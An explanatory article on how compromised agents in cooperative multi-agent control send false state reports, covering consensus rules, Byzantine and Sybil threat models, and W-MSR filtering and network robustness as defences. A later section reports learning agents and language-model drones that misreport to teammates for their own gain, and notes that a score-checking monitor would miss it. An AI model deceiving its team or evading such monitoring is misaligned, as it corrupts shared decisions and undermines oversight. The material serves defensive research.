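# False state reports in cooperative multi-agent control: threat models with compromised agents

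## How cooperating agents use one another's reports

Cooperative multi-agent control is the branch of control engineering that deals with teams of robots, vehicles or software controllers that carry out a task together, often with no central computer in charge. Each member of the team, called an agent, senses, acts and exchanges data with some of the others. Much of what an agent does next depends on the data it receives, which may be another agent's position, speed, heading or estimate of a quantity that the whole team is trying to measure. The value an agent sends about itself or its surroundings is its reported state. Designers commonly assume that the reported state matches the true state, apart from noise. Researchers who study false state reports instead suppose that an adversary controls some of the agents, called compromised agents, and work out what happens to the normal agents,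 which keep following their control rule and reporting truthfully.

Teams depend on reports because no single agent sees enough. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) describes a million agents that need to compute the average of their starting values when each can talk to only six others. No agent could collect all the values itself, but the whole network can still reach the average if every agent keeps adjusting its own value towards those it hears.

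### The network and the averaging rule

Researchers represent the team as a directed graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow from agent j to agent i whenever i receives what j sends. The arrows have a direction because communication can be one-way. For example, a drone with a weak transmitter may receive signals from a ground station that cannot receive the drone's. The agents whose arrows lead to i are the neighbours of i, and their number is its degree, d_i. Neighbours need not be close together, although in many robot teams radio range determines which agents can receive each other's signals.

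The standard rule for such a network, in the form that LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, give it, is the linear consensus update. Every agent i starts with a number x_i[0], perhaps a measurement or a vote. At each time step t all agents send their current numbers along the arrows, and each then replaces its own number with a weighted average:

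x_i[t+1] = sum of w_ij x_j[t], taken over agent i itself and all its neighbours j.

The weight w_ij is the share that agent i gives to the value from agent j. Each agent's weights sum to one, and each weight in use must be at least some fixed positive number, so that no neighbour's influence fades over time. A simple choice is w_ij = 1/(1 + d_i), which gives an agent's own value and each neighbour's value equal weight. These weights do not give the fastest convergence, but an agent can compute them by counting its neighbours, whereas the fastest weights require knowledge of the whole network.

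Because the weights are positive and sum to one, an agent's new value lies between the lowest and highest values used to compute it. The spread of values in a team of normal agents therefore never grows. In a fixed network, the spread shrinks to zero if and only if at least one agent has a path of arrows to every other agent. All agents then approach a common value, which is a weighted average of their starting values. Control engineers call this agreement consensus. The common value is the plain average if, for every agent, the total weight it gives to others equals the total weight others give to it.

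A small rearrangement shows where the trouble with false reports comes from. Because the weights sum to one, the update is the same as

x_i[t+1] = x_i[t] + sum of w_ij (x_j[t] − x_i[t]).

The rule pulls agent i towards each neighbour's reported value in proportion to the gap between that value and agent i's own. It does not cap the pull or check whether the report is plausible.

This rule has many applications, including meeting at one point, formation control, flocking, attitude alignment and sensor networks (Ren, Beard and Atkins, 2007). In *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003) analysed a flocking model in which agents move in a plane at the same speed, and each repeatedly sets its heading to the average of its own heading and those of all agents within a fixed radius. The graph changes as the agents move. They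 proved that all headings still converge to a common one if the agents are linked often enough, even if the graph never joins them all at any single moment.

### Formations

Vehicles in formation should not agree on one position, since that would be a collision. They should keep set distances. Let r_ij be the desired displacement from vehicle i to vehicle j. Olfati-Saber and colleagues write the controller in continuous time; in steps, with the simple weights above, it reads

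x_i[t+1] = x_i[t] + 1/(1 + d_i) × sum of (x_j[t] − x_i[t] − r_ij).

A vehicle stops adjusting when every neighbour appears to be where the formation requires. This is the same update as before, with a change of variables. Let s_i be vehicle i's slot in the formation, so that r_ij = s_j − s_i, and let y_i = x_i − s_i be the formation's origin as implied by vehicle i's own position. The bracket then becomes y_j − y_i, and the vehicles are running plain consensus on the origin. *Consensus strategies for cooperative control of vehicle formations* (Ren, 2007) uses the same approach for vehicles whose acceleration is under control. The designer chooses suitable quantities for the vehicles to agree on, and agreement produces the formation. Several older schemes, including leader–follower control, fit into that framework. Results about false values in the averaging rule therefore apply to formations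 with little change.

### Learned policies with messages

Engineers can also train the rule instead of writing it by hand. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents act in a shared environment, usually a simulator, and training adjusts each agent's policy to increase a reward. A policy is the function, typically a neural network, that turns an agent's observations into actions. If the agents exchange messages, each policy also produces a list of numbers that the other agents use alongside their own observations. Nobody has to specify what the numbers stand for. Training can arrive at any encoding that helps the team earn reward, so a message may have no human meaning, and one number in it might mix a position with an intended turn. A reported speed is false if it differs from the true speed, but a learned message may have no true value to compare it with, so the natural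 definition of a false message is one that differs from what the agent's own policy would have sent. The damage from a false message is also harder to predict. Under the averaging rule, anyone who knows the weights can calculate how far a false value moves its receivers, whereas a neural network may react strongly to a small change in a message and hardly at all to a large one.

### Four agents, one of which never moves

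In a network of four agents, each hears the other three. Every agent has degree 3, so the averaging rule puts a weight of 1/4 on the agent's own value and on each report. Three agents are normal and start at 10, 12 and 14, which might be temperature readings. An adversary controls the fourth and makes it report 50 at every step, whatever the others send.

At the first step each normal agent averages the same four numbers and gets (10 + 12 + 14 + 50)/4 = 21.5. From then on the three share one value, x, and the rule reduces to

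x[t+1] = (3x[t] + 50)/4, or equally 50 − x[t+1] = 3/4 × (50 − x[t]).

The gap to 50 shrinks by a quarter at each step, and the three can settle only at 50.

| Step | Normal agents | Fourth agent's report | Gap to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 12, 14 | 50 | 40, 38, 36 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 50 | 28.5 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 50 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 34.0 | 50 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 50 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 47.9 | 50 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 49.9 | 50 | 0.1 |

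Suppose instead that the fourth agent is honest but has a broken sensor, so it starts at 50 and then follows the rule like the others. All four agents reach 21.5 after one step and stay there. That is a poor estimate, because the other three would have settled on 12 without the fourth, but the bad reading enters the average only once, with a weight of one quarter. The compromised agent repeats the same reading at every step, so that reading eventually gets all the weight.

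The three normal agents agree from the first step, so an operator who checked only for disagreement would find nothing wrong. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore call a consensus resilient only if the normal agents converge to a common value and their values never leave the interval between their lowest and highest starting values, here 10 to 14. The example meets the first condition but immediately breaks the second. They mention two uses where this matters. When sensors must settle on one measurement, an adversary able to push the result outside the interval can make the error as large as it likes. In a swarm of robots, a single member could drag the whole swarm in any direction.

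A larger team converges more slowly to the same resting point of 50. With n agents that all hear one another, the gap is multiplied by (n − 1)/n at each step. For a hundred agents this factor is 0.99, so the gap takes about 69 steps to halve.

Distance does not protect an agent either. Suppose the same four agents are in a line, each receiving reports only from the agents next to it, with the compromised one at the far end beside the agent that starts at 14. The agent at the near end starts at 10 and never receives a report from the compromised one. Its values are 10, 11, 11.5, 13.8 and 16.4, so it leaves the interval at the fourth step, and it too approaches 50. Its only neighbour is a normal agent that reports truthfully, but that neighbour's true value has already moved.

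Both cases are instances of a general result about the unprotected rule, that a single agent can bring the whole network to a value it chooses by holding its own value constant. LeBlanc and colleagues credit this result to Jadbabaie and colleagues and to Gupta, Langbort and Murray's *When are Distributed Algorithms Robust?* (2006). It follows from the condition for consensus given earlier. An agent that never updates behaves as if no arrows led to it. If paths of arrows still lead from it to every other agent, the network meets the condition and all the agents reach a common value, which must be the constant agent's value because that agent never moves. Agents that no such path reaches are not influenced by it, but they are also cut off from part of the team.

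In Jadbabaie and colleagues' paper, the constant agent is a leader with a fixed heading. They prove that the other agents will follow it provided they remain linked to it often enough, directly or through one another. The mathematics is the same for an attacker, which differs from a leader only in that the designers did not want the team to follow it. Olfati-Saber and colleagues distinguish between agents that need only agree on something and agents that must compute a particular function of their starting values, such as the average. One agent that never changes its value does no harm in the first case, but in the second it defeats the task even though everyone agrees in the end. Two agents that hold different constant values prevent the group from agreeing at all. For example, if two normal agents are in a line between an agent fixed at 0 and another fixed at 50, the normal agents settle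 at about 16.7 and 33.3.

For vehicles, the error appears as a change in spacing. Suppose three vehicles that all receive one another's reports are in formation at 0, 10 and 20 metres. The third stays at 20 but starts reporting 26, and the other two rely only on its reports to locate it. They infer that the formation has moved forward by 6 metres and correct a third of the remaining error at each step, moving first to 2 and 12 and eventually to 6 and 16. Each then calculates that it is in its proper place, but the true gap between the second and third vehicles has shrunk from 10 metres to 4. A range sensor on the second vehicle would reveal the false report, which is one reason a model's assumptions about what normal agents can measure for themselves matter so much.

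### What a threat model has to specify

The four-agent example relies on several unstated assumptions about the adversary, and changing any of them would change the result. A threat model is an explicit statement of such assumptions, given as answers to three questions.

Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe cooperation informally as "giving consent to providing one's state and following a common protocol", and a compromised agent can violate either condition. The vehicle that is at 20 but reports 26 gives a false state. The fourth agent in the averaging example arguably reports its true value, 50, but breaks the protocol by refusing to update it. Whoever defines the threat model must also specify whether a compromised agent sends the same false value to all its neighbours, as a malicious agent does, or can send each a different one, as a Byzantine agent can.

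A single compromised agent can steer a team whose agents average every report they receive. Normal agents can resist better if they discard the most extreme reports before averaging, as they do under the W-MSR rule. They have to know how many reports to discard, so any such guarantee depends on an assumed bound on the number of compromised agents. LeBlanc and colleagues use "threat model" to mean how a compromised agent can behave, and treat the bound separately as the "scope" of the threat. The position of the compromised agents also matters, because an agent that many others hear can do damage that an agent at the edge of the network cannot.

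*Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) assumes that a malicious agent may know every other agent's value, the full network, the normal agents' update rules, and the identities and plans of its fellow adversaries. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a guarantee that holds against such an adversary also holds against a less informed one of the same kind. The adversary in the four-agent example needed none of this knowledge, because the normal agents accept any value they receive, including a constant report of 50. Knowledge becomes useful once the normal agents filter or check reports, since the adversary then has to judge which false values will get through.

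## What counts as a compromised agent

The most exact definitions of a compromised agent compare its behaviour with the rule that its designers gave it. LeBlanc and colleagues write that rule in a general form, x_i[t+1] = f_i(values at step t), where f_i takes agent i's own value and the values it receives. The function can be the averaging rule or anything else the designers choose. A normal agent applies f_i at every step and sends its current value, x_i[t], to all its receivers. LeBlanc and colleagues define two kinds of departure:

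- A malicious agent sends x_i[t] to all its receivers at every step, but at one or more steps it computes its value with some function other than f_i.
- A Byzantine agent, at one or more steps, either sends different values to different receivers or uses some function other than f_i.

Malicious and Byzantine agents can both choose their values freely and coordinate with other compromised agents, but a malicious agent must send the same value to all receivers at a given step. Every malicious agent is therefore also Byzantine, though not every Byzantine agent is malicious. Neither definition requires intent or harm. Departing from the prescribed behavior at a single step is enough, so an agent with a software fault qualifies just as one controlled by an intruder does.

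On this definition a malicious agent sends its own value, but it can set that value to anything because the value is only a number in memory. A vehicle's position, however, is a physical fact. Suppose a vehicle applies the averaging rule to its true position but always adds 6 metres to what it reports. If it had applied the rule to the reported position, averaging with the other vehicles' reports would have removed part of the 6 metres at the next step. The reports therefore do not follow the rule, and the vehicle counts as malicious if x_i stands for the reported position.

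Neither definition covers an agent that lies about its starting value and then applies the rule faithfully to the false value, so the agent counts as normal. In the four-agent example, it would behave exactly like the honest agent with the broken sensor, which entered 50 once and moved the team to 21.5. The resilience condition does not guard against this either, because the false 50 is one of the normal starting values that set the permitted interval.

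### Broadcast and point-to-point links

Even in that small network, only a Byzantine agent can keep the other three from agreeing, because it can send them different values. A malicious agent sends all three the same number, so they agree from the first step, although it can choose the value they end up at. Suppose the fourth agent is Byzantine and at every step sends 50 to the agent that starts at 10, 12 to the agent that starts at 12, and −26 to the agent that starts at 14. The three normal values add up to 36, so the agents compute (36 + 50)/4 = 21.5, (36 + 12)/4 = 12 and (36 − 26)/4 = 2.5. These also add up to 36, so every later step produces the same three values and the agents never agree.

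Whether an agent can send different values to different neighbours depends largely on the communication hardware. If agents broadcast by radio, every receiver in range gets the same value. If they observe one another with cameras or range sensors, they all see the same body in the same place. LeBlanc and colleagues consider the malicious model natural for both cases, whereas a network of separate point-to-point links leaves room for Byzantine behaviour. In their 2012 paper, they present the restriction as an assumption about how the network is built, so it does not rely on the adversary's restraint.

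The assumption can fail on real equipment. A radio that sends each neighbour its own addressed packet works as a set of point-to-point links if receivers ignore packets addressed to others. A directional antenna could have the same effect.

### Crashed and non-colluding agents

A crashed agent stops, and how much harm this does depends on what its neighbours receive afterwards. If the fourth agent in the example sends 50 once and then goes silent, the other three reach 21.5 and stay there as they continue averaging among themselves. But if the agents are robots that observe one another's positions, a robot that breaks down at position 50 remains visible there. Its neighbours keep including that position in their averages and drift towards it, just as they would if an adversary had placed the robot there.

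Definitions differ on whether a malicious agent may also go silent. The 2013 definition requires it to send a value at every step. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) allows it to send nothing, so its malicious model includes crashes. The paper also lets agents relay values from agents several links away, and a malicious agent may alter the values it relays. One agent can then inject several false values at once, so discarding the F highest and F lowest values no longer removes them all. Receivers instead discard extreme values that as few as F agents could have produced.

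In the 2012 paper, non-colluding agents do not know the layout of the network, which other agents are misbehaving, or the values of agents that are not their neighbours. Malicious agents may know all of this, so a team that can withstand non-colluding agents may still fail against malicious ones that coordinate their reports.

### The Byzantine generals

The idea of a participant that gives different accounts to different listeners comes from work on reliable computers. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studied processors that must agree even though some are faulty. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault. The paper showed that one processor sending inconsistent information can defeat any traditional three-processor algorithm. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*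 (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) returned to the subject, and Lamport says he wrote it mainly to give the problem a new name.

In the story, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may do anything. A solution must meet two conditions:

- Agreement: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- Obedience: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

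With three generals and one traitor, no method can guarantee both agreement and obedience. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Obedience requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as in the first case, so he must still attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat because he received an order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do different things, which violates agreement.

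Three generals cannot cope with one traitor, and this result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let 3F generals cope with F traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of F generals. One traitor among the three would control only F parts, so the three could cope with the traitor, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3F + 1 members to cope with F traitors.

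A commander and three lieutenants can tolerate one traitor among them. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two copies of the true order. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and relay his orders accurately, so they all hold the same three orders and make the same decision, even if those orders conflict.

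Teams of robots usually need to agree on a number only approximately, but Lamport and colleagues show that this is no easier than exact agreement. In their version, loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time ordered if the commander is loyal. If three generals could manage this with one traitor, the commander could use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat, and one in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other had not reached one. Two loyal lieutenants would never be more than ten minutes apart, so one could not attack while the other retreated. The three generals would then have reached exact agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible.

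The proof that three generals cannot reach agreement when one is a traitor depends on the commander's ability to send the two lieutenants different orders. If he has to shout one order that both hear, each can obey it, and three generals can tolerate one traitor. A bound on the number of compromised agents, whether in the whole network (F-total) or among any normal agent's neighbours (F-local), therefore means little unless we also specify how those agents can behave.

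The word "Byzantine" has since acquired several meanings. For LeBlanc and colleagues, it includes agents that send the same false value to everyone. In *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs*, Lee and Panagou (2025) study followers that try to track a leader's value. The followers first exchange yes-or-no flags to work out whether they are well enough connected to do so. An adversary can falsify both its value and its flag, but it must send a value to all its receivers at every step. Lee and Panagou call this adversary a slight modification of the Byzantine agent. Some researchers studying learned policies use the word for an agent whose observations or actions an adversary corrupts, even if the adversary does not target its messages.

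### Altered links, deceived sensors and invented identities

Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered and that its receiver knows who sent it. A traitor can therefore lie in his own messages but cannot interfere with messages between two loyal generals. Other attacks produce false reports without taking over the apparent sender, or by adding fictitious agents.

| Source of the false report | Who knows the truth | Whose actions change | What can expose it |
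|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised sender | The sender | Possibly the sender's, then its receivers' | Independent measurements or other agents' reports |
| Link attacker | The sender | The receivers' first | A check that nobody altered the message |
| Deceived sensor | Not the sender | The sender's own, then its receivers' | A second sensor or another agent's measurement |
| Invented identities | The agent behind them | The receivers' | A trusted register, or seeing the agents |

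A link attacker alters messages between two normal agents. The sender keeps applying its rule and responding to its neighbours, but the receiver can't distinguish the altered message from a false report by the sender. Results about Byzantine agents can cover this case if the analyst counts the sender as Byzantine, but the sender then loses the guarantee's protection, which applies only to normal agents. An attacker that alters one link from each of five agents also counts as five compromised agents, even if it controls none of them.

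An agent with a deceived sensor can send false reports even though its software is intact. For instance, an adversary who transmits counterfeit satellite-navigation signals can mislead a drone about its position without touching its software. The drone then flies to the wrong place and reports a false position while working as designed. Tampering with the links inside an agent, such as the one from sensor to controller, can have a similar effect. Under LeBlanc and colleagues' definitions, the agent is still normal if the false reading affects only its starting value. If the false reading distorts the agent's reports at every step, they may look the same as a malicious agent's. The adversary still has less freedom than one who controls the agent, because it can act only through the agent's own software, which might reject a sudden jump in position.

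An adversary can also pretend to be several agents. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers with no prior contact share storage or computation. It distinguishes an entity (an actual participant) from an identity (the name by which others know it). Such networks rely on several independent participants for safety, but a computer that deals only with identities may pick the same participant several times without detecting it.

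The attack defeats filters that rely on a fixed F. Suppose a normal agent at 12 hears 10, 14 and 50, and uses W-MSR with F = 1, which discards one extreme value on each side of the agent's own. It drops 10 and 50 and averages 12 and 14 to get 13. If the compromised agent adds a second identity that also reports 50, the normal agent drops only one of the two 50s and averages 12, 14 and 50 to get 25.3. There is still only one compromised agent, but the receiver can count only identities. More generally, Douceur states that if each faulty participant can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty participants.

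Douceur argues that, without a trusted authority to certify identities, a large network cannot realistically stop one participant from posing as several. Members could set each newcomer a task that uses up its computing power, such as a puzzle, but a participant with ten times the minimum resources can pass as ten. If members test newcomers one after another, the same computer can pass every test and gain any number of identities. If a newcomer instead needs q existing members to vouch for it, q faulty members can admit as many false identities as they like.

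Members are easier to identify in most robot teams than in the networks Douceur had in mind. An operator who builds or buys the robots can register them and install a cryptographic key in each. Robots that can see one another can also notice when a supposed teammate has no body. Douceur excludes direct physical links from his model because they also help to identify the participant at the other end.

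### What a signature proves

Digital signatures don't prevent a compromised agent from sending false reports, because the agent has a valid private key and can sign a false value as easily as a true one. A signature only lets anyone with the matching public key check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has changed it since. Yuan and Ishii suggest using signatures so that receivers can confirm which neighbour sent a message, but their receivers still have to discard extreme values. In the four-agent example, the fourth agent could attach a valid signature to its report of 50 at every step, and the other three would still drift to 50.

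The generals problem leads to the same conclusion. Lamport and colleagues show that generals who can send unforgeable written messages can cope with any number of traitors. In the three-party case, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from the commander, and a commander who signs two different orders is exposed once the lieutenants compare them. But signatures guarantee only that the loyal generals agree on an order. If a traitorous commander signs the same bad order for everyone, the loyal lieutenants all obey it and both conditions hold. The equivalent in a team of vehicles is that every vehicle believes the same false speed. In his note on the earlier paper, Lamport says that 2F + 1 processors are enough with signatures, which leaves the truthful processors in the majority.

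Authentication arguably removes a large part of the threat. It exposes an attacker on a communication link who alters messages and, with a trusted register of keys, keeps out invented identities. If the original source signs a value, a compromised agent that relays it cannot alter it undetected. Two conflicting values signed by the same agent for the same step are evidence that the agent is Byzantine. A designer who adds signatures can therefore justify a narrower threat model, in which the compromised sender is the main remaining case.

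Even when messages are signed, an outsider who attacks a link can block them, or replay an old one that carries no time or step number. An outsider who steals an agent's key looks to receivers like that agent. Encryption can also increase the threat from insiders. Douceur notes that participants on a broadcast medium can use public-key cryptography to set up private point-to-point channels. A robot team that did this would lose the main benefit of broadcasting, because no agent could overhear what a compromised neighbour told the others.

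### Agents that misreport without an attacker

The definitions so far leave open whether an agent can count as compromised when no outsider controls it. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, produced such an agent by changing only its reward. They first trained teams of simulated agents to increase the team's total reward. The agents moved around a grid and exchanged learned messages with others within range. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one and trained it to increase its own reward while the other policies stayed fixed. This training accounted for how its messages changed the other agents' actions, so it could learn to send messages that made them act in its favour.

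The experiments used three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents earn rewards for entering cells that no agent has visited. The split version also has six agents, but only cells in the right-hand half of the grid earn rewards. In the path-planning task, 16 agents must reach their assigned goals without two occupying the same cell, and each earns a reward for every step it spends at its goal. The table gives the average return per agent, first for the cooperative agents and then for the self-interested agent.

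| Task | Fully cooperative team | Self-interested agent cannot send messages | Self-interested agent can send messages | After the others retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112% respectively. In path planning, nearly all the harm to the other agents came from the messages, since they lost about one point when the self-interested agent was silent and about 20 when it could send. The size of the self-interested agent's gain in that task is uncertain because its return when silent was 17.8 with a standard deviation of 19.8.

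To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's surroundings from its messages. This worked well for the cooperative agents but much less well for the self-interested one. The self-interested agent's messages also gave the other agents a false picture of which cells the team had covered. This is stronger evidence of false reporting than the poor reconstruction, which alone shows only that the agent used a different code.

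The false messages helped the self-interested agent only because the agents competed for something. When Blumenkamp and Prorok gave the agents separate areas with nothing to compete for, the self-interested agent's ability to communicate made no difference to performance. That is one control environment, but it fits the explanation that the agent misled others only when doing so left more reward for itself. The advantage also depended on the other agents' policies staying fixed. Once those agents resumed training, they recovered most of their losses, and the self-interested agent did worse than it had when silent.

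*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that run on language models. In one simulation, a coordinator chooses grid cells for two drones to explore, and each cell is worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. The first drone knows the true values and passes the list to the second, which has no other source of information. The second drone picks a cell, and the first then picks from those left. Both drones have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

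The first drone misreported 72 of 128 values (56%) without any outside interference. It misreported in all eight runs, at rates from 37.5% to 75%. The most common changes were reporting a 2 as a 1 and a 1 as a 2. Huang and colleagues attribute the misreporting to the mix of team and individual goals and to the second drone's inability to check the values. All eight runs used the same goals, so they do not show how often the drone would have misreported with no individual score to gain. Random copying errors are an unlikely explanation, though, because the changes tended to steer the second drone away from the best cells.

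Both agents fit the behavioural definition, since they depart from the reporting that their teams rely on, but neither fits a definition that requires an adversary in control. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent is malicious rather than Byzantine because it sends the same message to all its neighbours at any given time. That distinction does not apply to the drone's list, which has only one receiver. If the coordinator had signed the cell values, the second drone could have detected any change to them, but no signature could have exposed the self-interested agent, because its false messages were about its own observations.

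A guarantee that holds against anything a malicious agent might do would cover both agents, whatever their goals, but a monitor that looks for damage to the team could miss them. In the first round of an example from Huang and colleagues, one drone reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0 and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone took the cell worth 1, leaving the cell worth 2 for the first. Their total of 3 was the highest that any two cells on the list could give, so a monitor checking the team's score would have found nothing wrong.

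## How many agents may be compromised

No rule can protect a normal agent if an adversary controls everyone it hears from, so guarantees against false reports usually assume a limit on the number of compromised agents. LeBlanc and colleagues state the limit in three ways:

- F-total: the adversary controls at most F agents in the whole network.
- F-local: the adversary controls at most F of the neighbours of any normal agent.
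- f-fraction local: the adversary controls at most a fraction f of the neighbours of any normal agent.

An F-total set of compromised agents is always F-local, but an F-local set can hold many more than F agents. Picture nine agents in a ring, each hearing only the two next to it. C stands for a compromised agent and N for a normal one, and the last agent is next to the first:

C – N – N – C – N – N – C – N – N

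Every normal agent has one compromised neighbour and one normal neighbour. The compromised set is therefore 1-local, even though it has three members. In a ring of 900 agents with the same pattern, the set would have 300 members and still be 1-local. If all agents hear one another, every normal agent has all the compromised agents as neighbours, so the local and total counts are equal.

The fraction bound suits networks where some agents hear from many others and some hear from few. With f = 1/4, an agent with twelve neighbours can have at most three compromised ones, while an agent with three neighbours can have none. LeBlanc and colleagues took the idea from research on social contagion, where a person adopts a new behaviour once a large enough share of their contacts has done so.

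Both local bounds must hold at every time step. This is restrictive for mobile robots, because two compromised robots that start far apart can break a 1-local bound by approaching the same normal robot.

### Discarding extreme reports

The W-MSR rule uses F directly. At every step, each normal agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It looks at the values strictly above its own. If there are more than F, it discards the F highest, and otherwise it discards them all. It then does the same with the values strictly below its own.
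3. It averages its own value with those that remain, using positive weights that sum to one.

Under the fraction bound, each agent replaces F with f times its number of neighbours, rounded down. It needs no other information about the network and does not have to identify which neighbours are compromised.

In the four-agent example, the normal agents start at 10, 12 and 14, and the fourth always reports 50. With F = 1 and equal weights, the first step goes as follows:

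- The agent at 10 discards 50. It hears nothing below its own value, so it averages 10, 12 and 14 and moves to 12.
- The agent at 12 discards 50 and 10, averages 12 and 14, and moves to 13.
- The agent at 14 also discards 50 and 10, averages 12 and 14, and moves to 13.

The two agents at 13 then stay there, because each discards the 50 and the third agent's lower value. The third agent starts at 12 and closes two thirds of its gap to 13 at each step, so all three settle at 13, rather than at 50 as they did under plain averaging.

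If each normal agent has at most F compromised neighbours, an adversary cannot make the normal agents in a team that uses W-MSR leave the range of their starting values. A report above every normal value can come only from a compromised agent, so it is among the F highest that a normal agent receives, and the agent discards it. The same reasoning applies to reports below every normal value. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that this holds for any network layout. The team may still fail to agree on a value within the range.

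The adversary can still influence where the agents settle within the range. The three normal agents would have averaged 12 on their own, and the constant report of 50 moved them to 13. A constant report of 10 would have moved them to about 10.8. LeBlanc and colleagues note that the attacker in one of their simulations could still steer the team to any value within its starting range, which their definition of resilient consensus permits. W-MSR therefore protects a team better when its honest starting values are closer together.

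That simulation had 14 agents, and the adversary controlled the one with the most neighbours. Under plain averaging, the adversary pulled the normal agents out of their starting range and prevented them from agreeing. Under W-MSR with F = 1, the normal agents stayed within that range and reached agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues then removed about half the directed links at random in nine out of every ten steps, and W-MSR still produced agreement, though more slowly.

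### Why connectivity does not measure tolerance

The connectivity of a network is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits it into separate parts. Earlier researchers treated it as the natural measure of how many compromised agents a team could tolerate. According to LeBlanc and colleagues' summary of that work, normal agents that communicate by broadcast have some way to reach agreement despite F compromised agents if the connectivity is at least 2F + 1, and an adversary can prevent agreement if it is 2F or less. The methods that achieve agreement generally require agents to know about routes through the network, so that they can compare reports that arrive by different paths. W-MSR agents know only what their neighbours tell them, and connectivity is a poor guide to how many compromised agents they can tolerate.

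LeBlanc and colleagues demonstrate this with eight agents in two groups of four. All the agents in a group hear one another, and each also has two neighbours in the other group. The network's connectivity is 5, or 2F + 1 for F = 2, so by the older measure it should tolerate two compromised agents.

Now suppose no agent is compromised, all agents in the first group start at 0, and all in the second start at 10. Each agent runs W-MSR with F = 2. An agent in the first group receives 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. It discards both 10s, averages the zeros and stays at 0. An agent in the second group discards both zeros and stays at 10, so the two groups never agree. Larger networks of this kind fail in the same way. For example, a network of two groups of 50 agents, in which each agent has two neighbours in the other group, stalls despite having a connectivity of 51.

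Many links connect the two groups, but no single agent has enough of them. Each agent can discard two values above its own and two below, so it needs at least three neighbours in the other group to guarantee that at least one of their values is included in its average.

### Robust networks

LeBlanc and colleagues turned this observation into a measure called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The groups need not cover the whole network. The network of two fours is 2-robust but not 3-robust, because no agent has more than two neighbours outside its own four. Only one group needs such a member to end a stall, because that member's value moves towards the other group's and the rest of its own group can then follow.

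This is not enough if the adversary can take the well-connected agent itself. LeBlanc and colleagues give a 3-robust network with two groups in which only one agent per group has three outside neighbours. If an adversary controls both of these agents and holds their values constant, the normal agents in the two groups never agree when they use F = 2. A stricter measure therefore also counts the well-connected agents. A network is (r,s)-robust if every pair of non-overlapping groups meets at least one of these conditions:

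- Every agent in the first group has r or more neighbours outside that group.
- Every agent in the second group has r or more neighbours outside that group.
- The two groups together contain at least s agents with r or more neighbours outside their own group.

The first two conditions allow for groups too small to contain s such agents. With s = 1, the definition reduces to r-robustness.

The table gives the 2013 paper's main results for W-MSR in a fixed network. The last column gives the size of the smallest team that can meet the condition, assuming that every member receives reports from all the others.

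| Compromised agents | Condition for resilient consensus | Smallest team |
|---|---|---|
| F-total, malicious | (F+1, F+1)-robust: necessary and sufficient | 2F + 1 |
| F-local, malicious | (2F+1)-robust: sufficient; (F+1)-robust: necessary | 4F + 1 for the sufficient condition |
| F-total or F-local, Byzantine | The network of normal agents is (F+1)-robust: necessary and sufficient | 3F + 1 |

The fraction bound leads to a similar result, based on the share of an agent's neighbours that are outside its group. Against malicious agents, it is necessary that in every pair of groups some agent has more than a fraction f of its neighbours outside its own group, and sufficient that this fraction exceeds 2f.

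### Why the F-total condition works

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose a network is not (F+1, F+1)-robust. Then two groups fail all three conditions, so at most F agents across both groups have F + 1 or more neighbours outside their own group, and each group contains at least one agent with fewer. The adversary controls the well-connected agents and holds their values constant. Suppose all agents in the first group start at a low value, all those in the second at a high value, and all others in between. Each normal agent in the low group has at most F neighbours outside the group, all with higher values, so it discards those values and keeps its own. The normal agents in the high group also keep their value, so the team never agrees.

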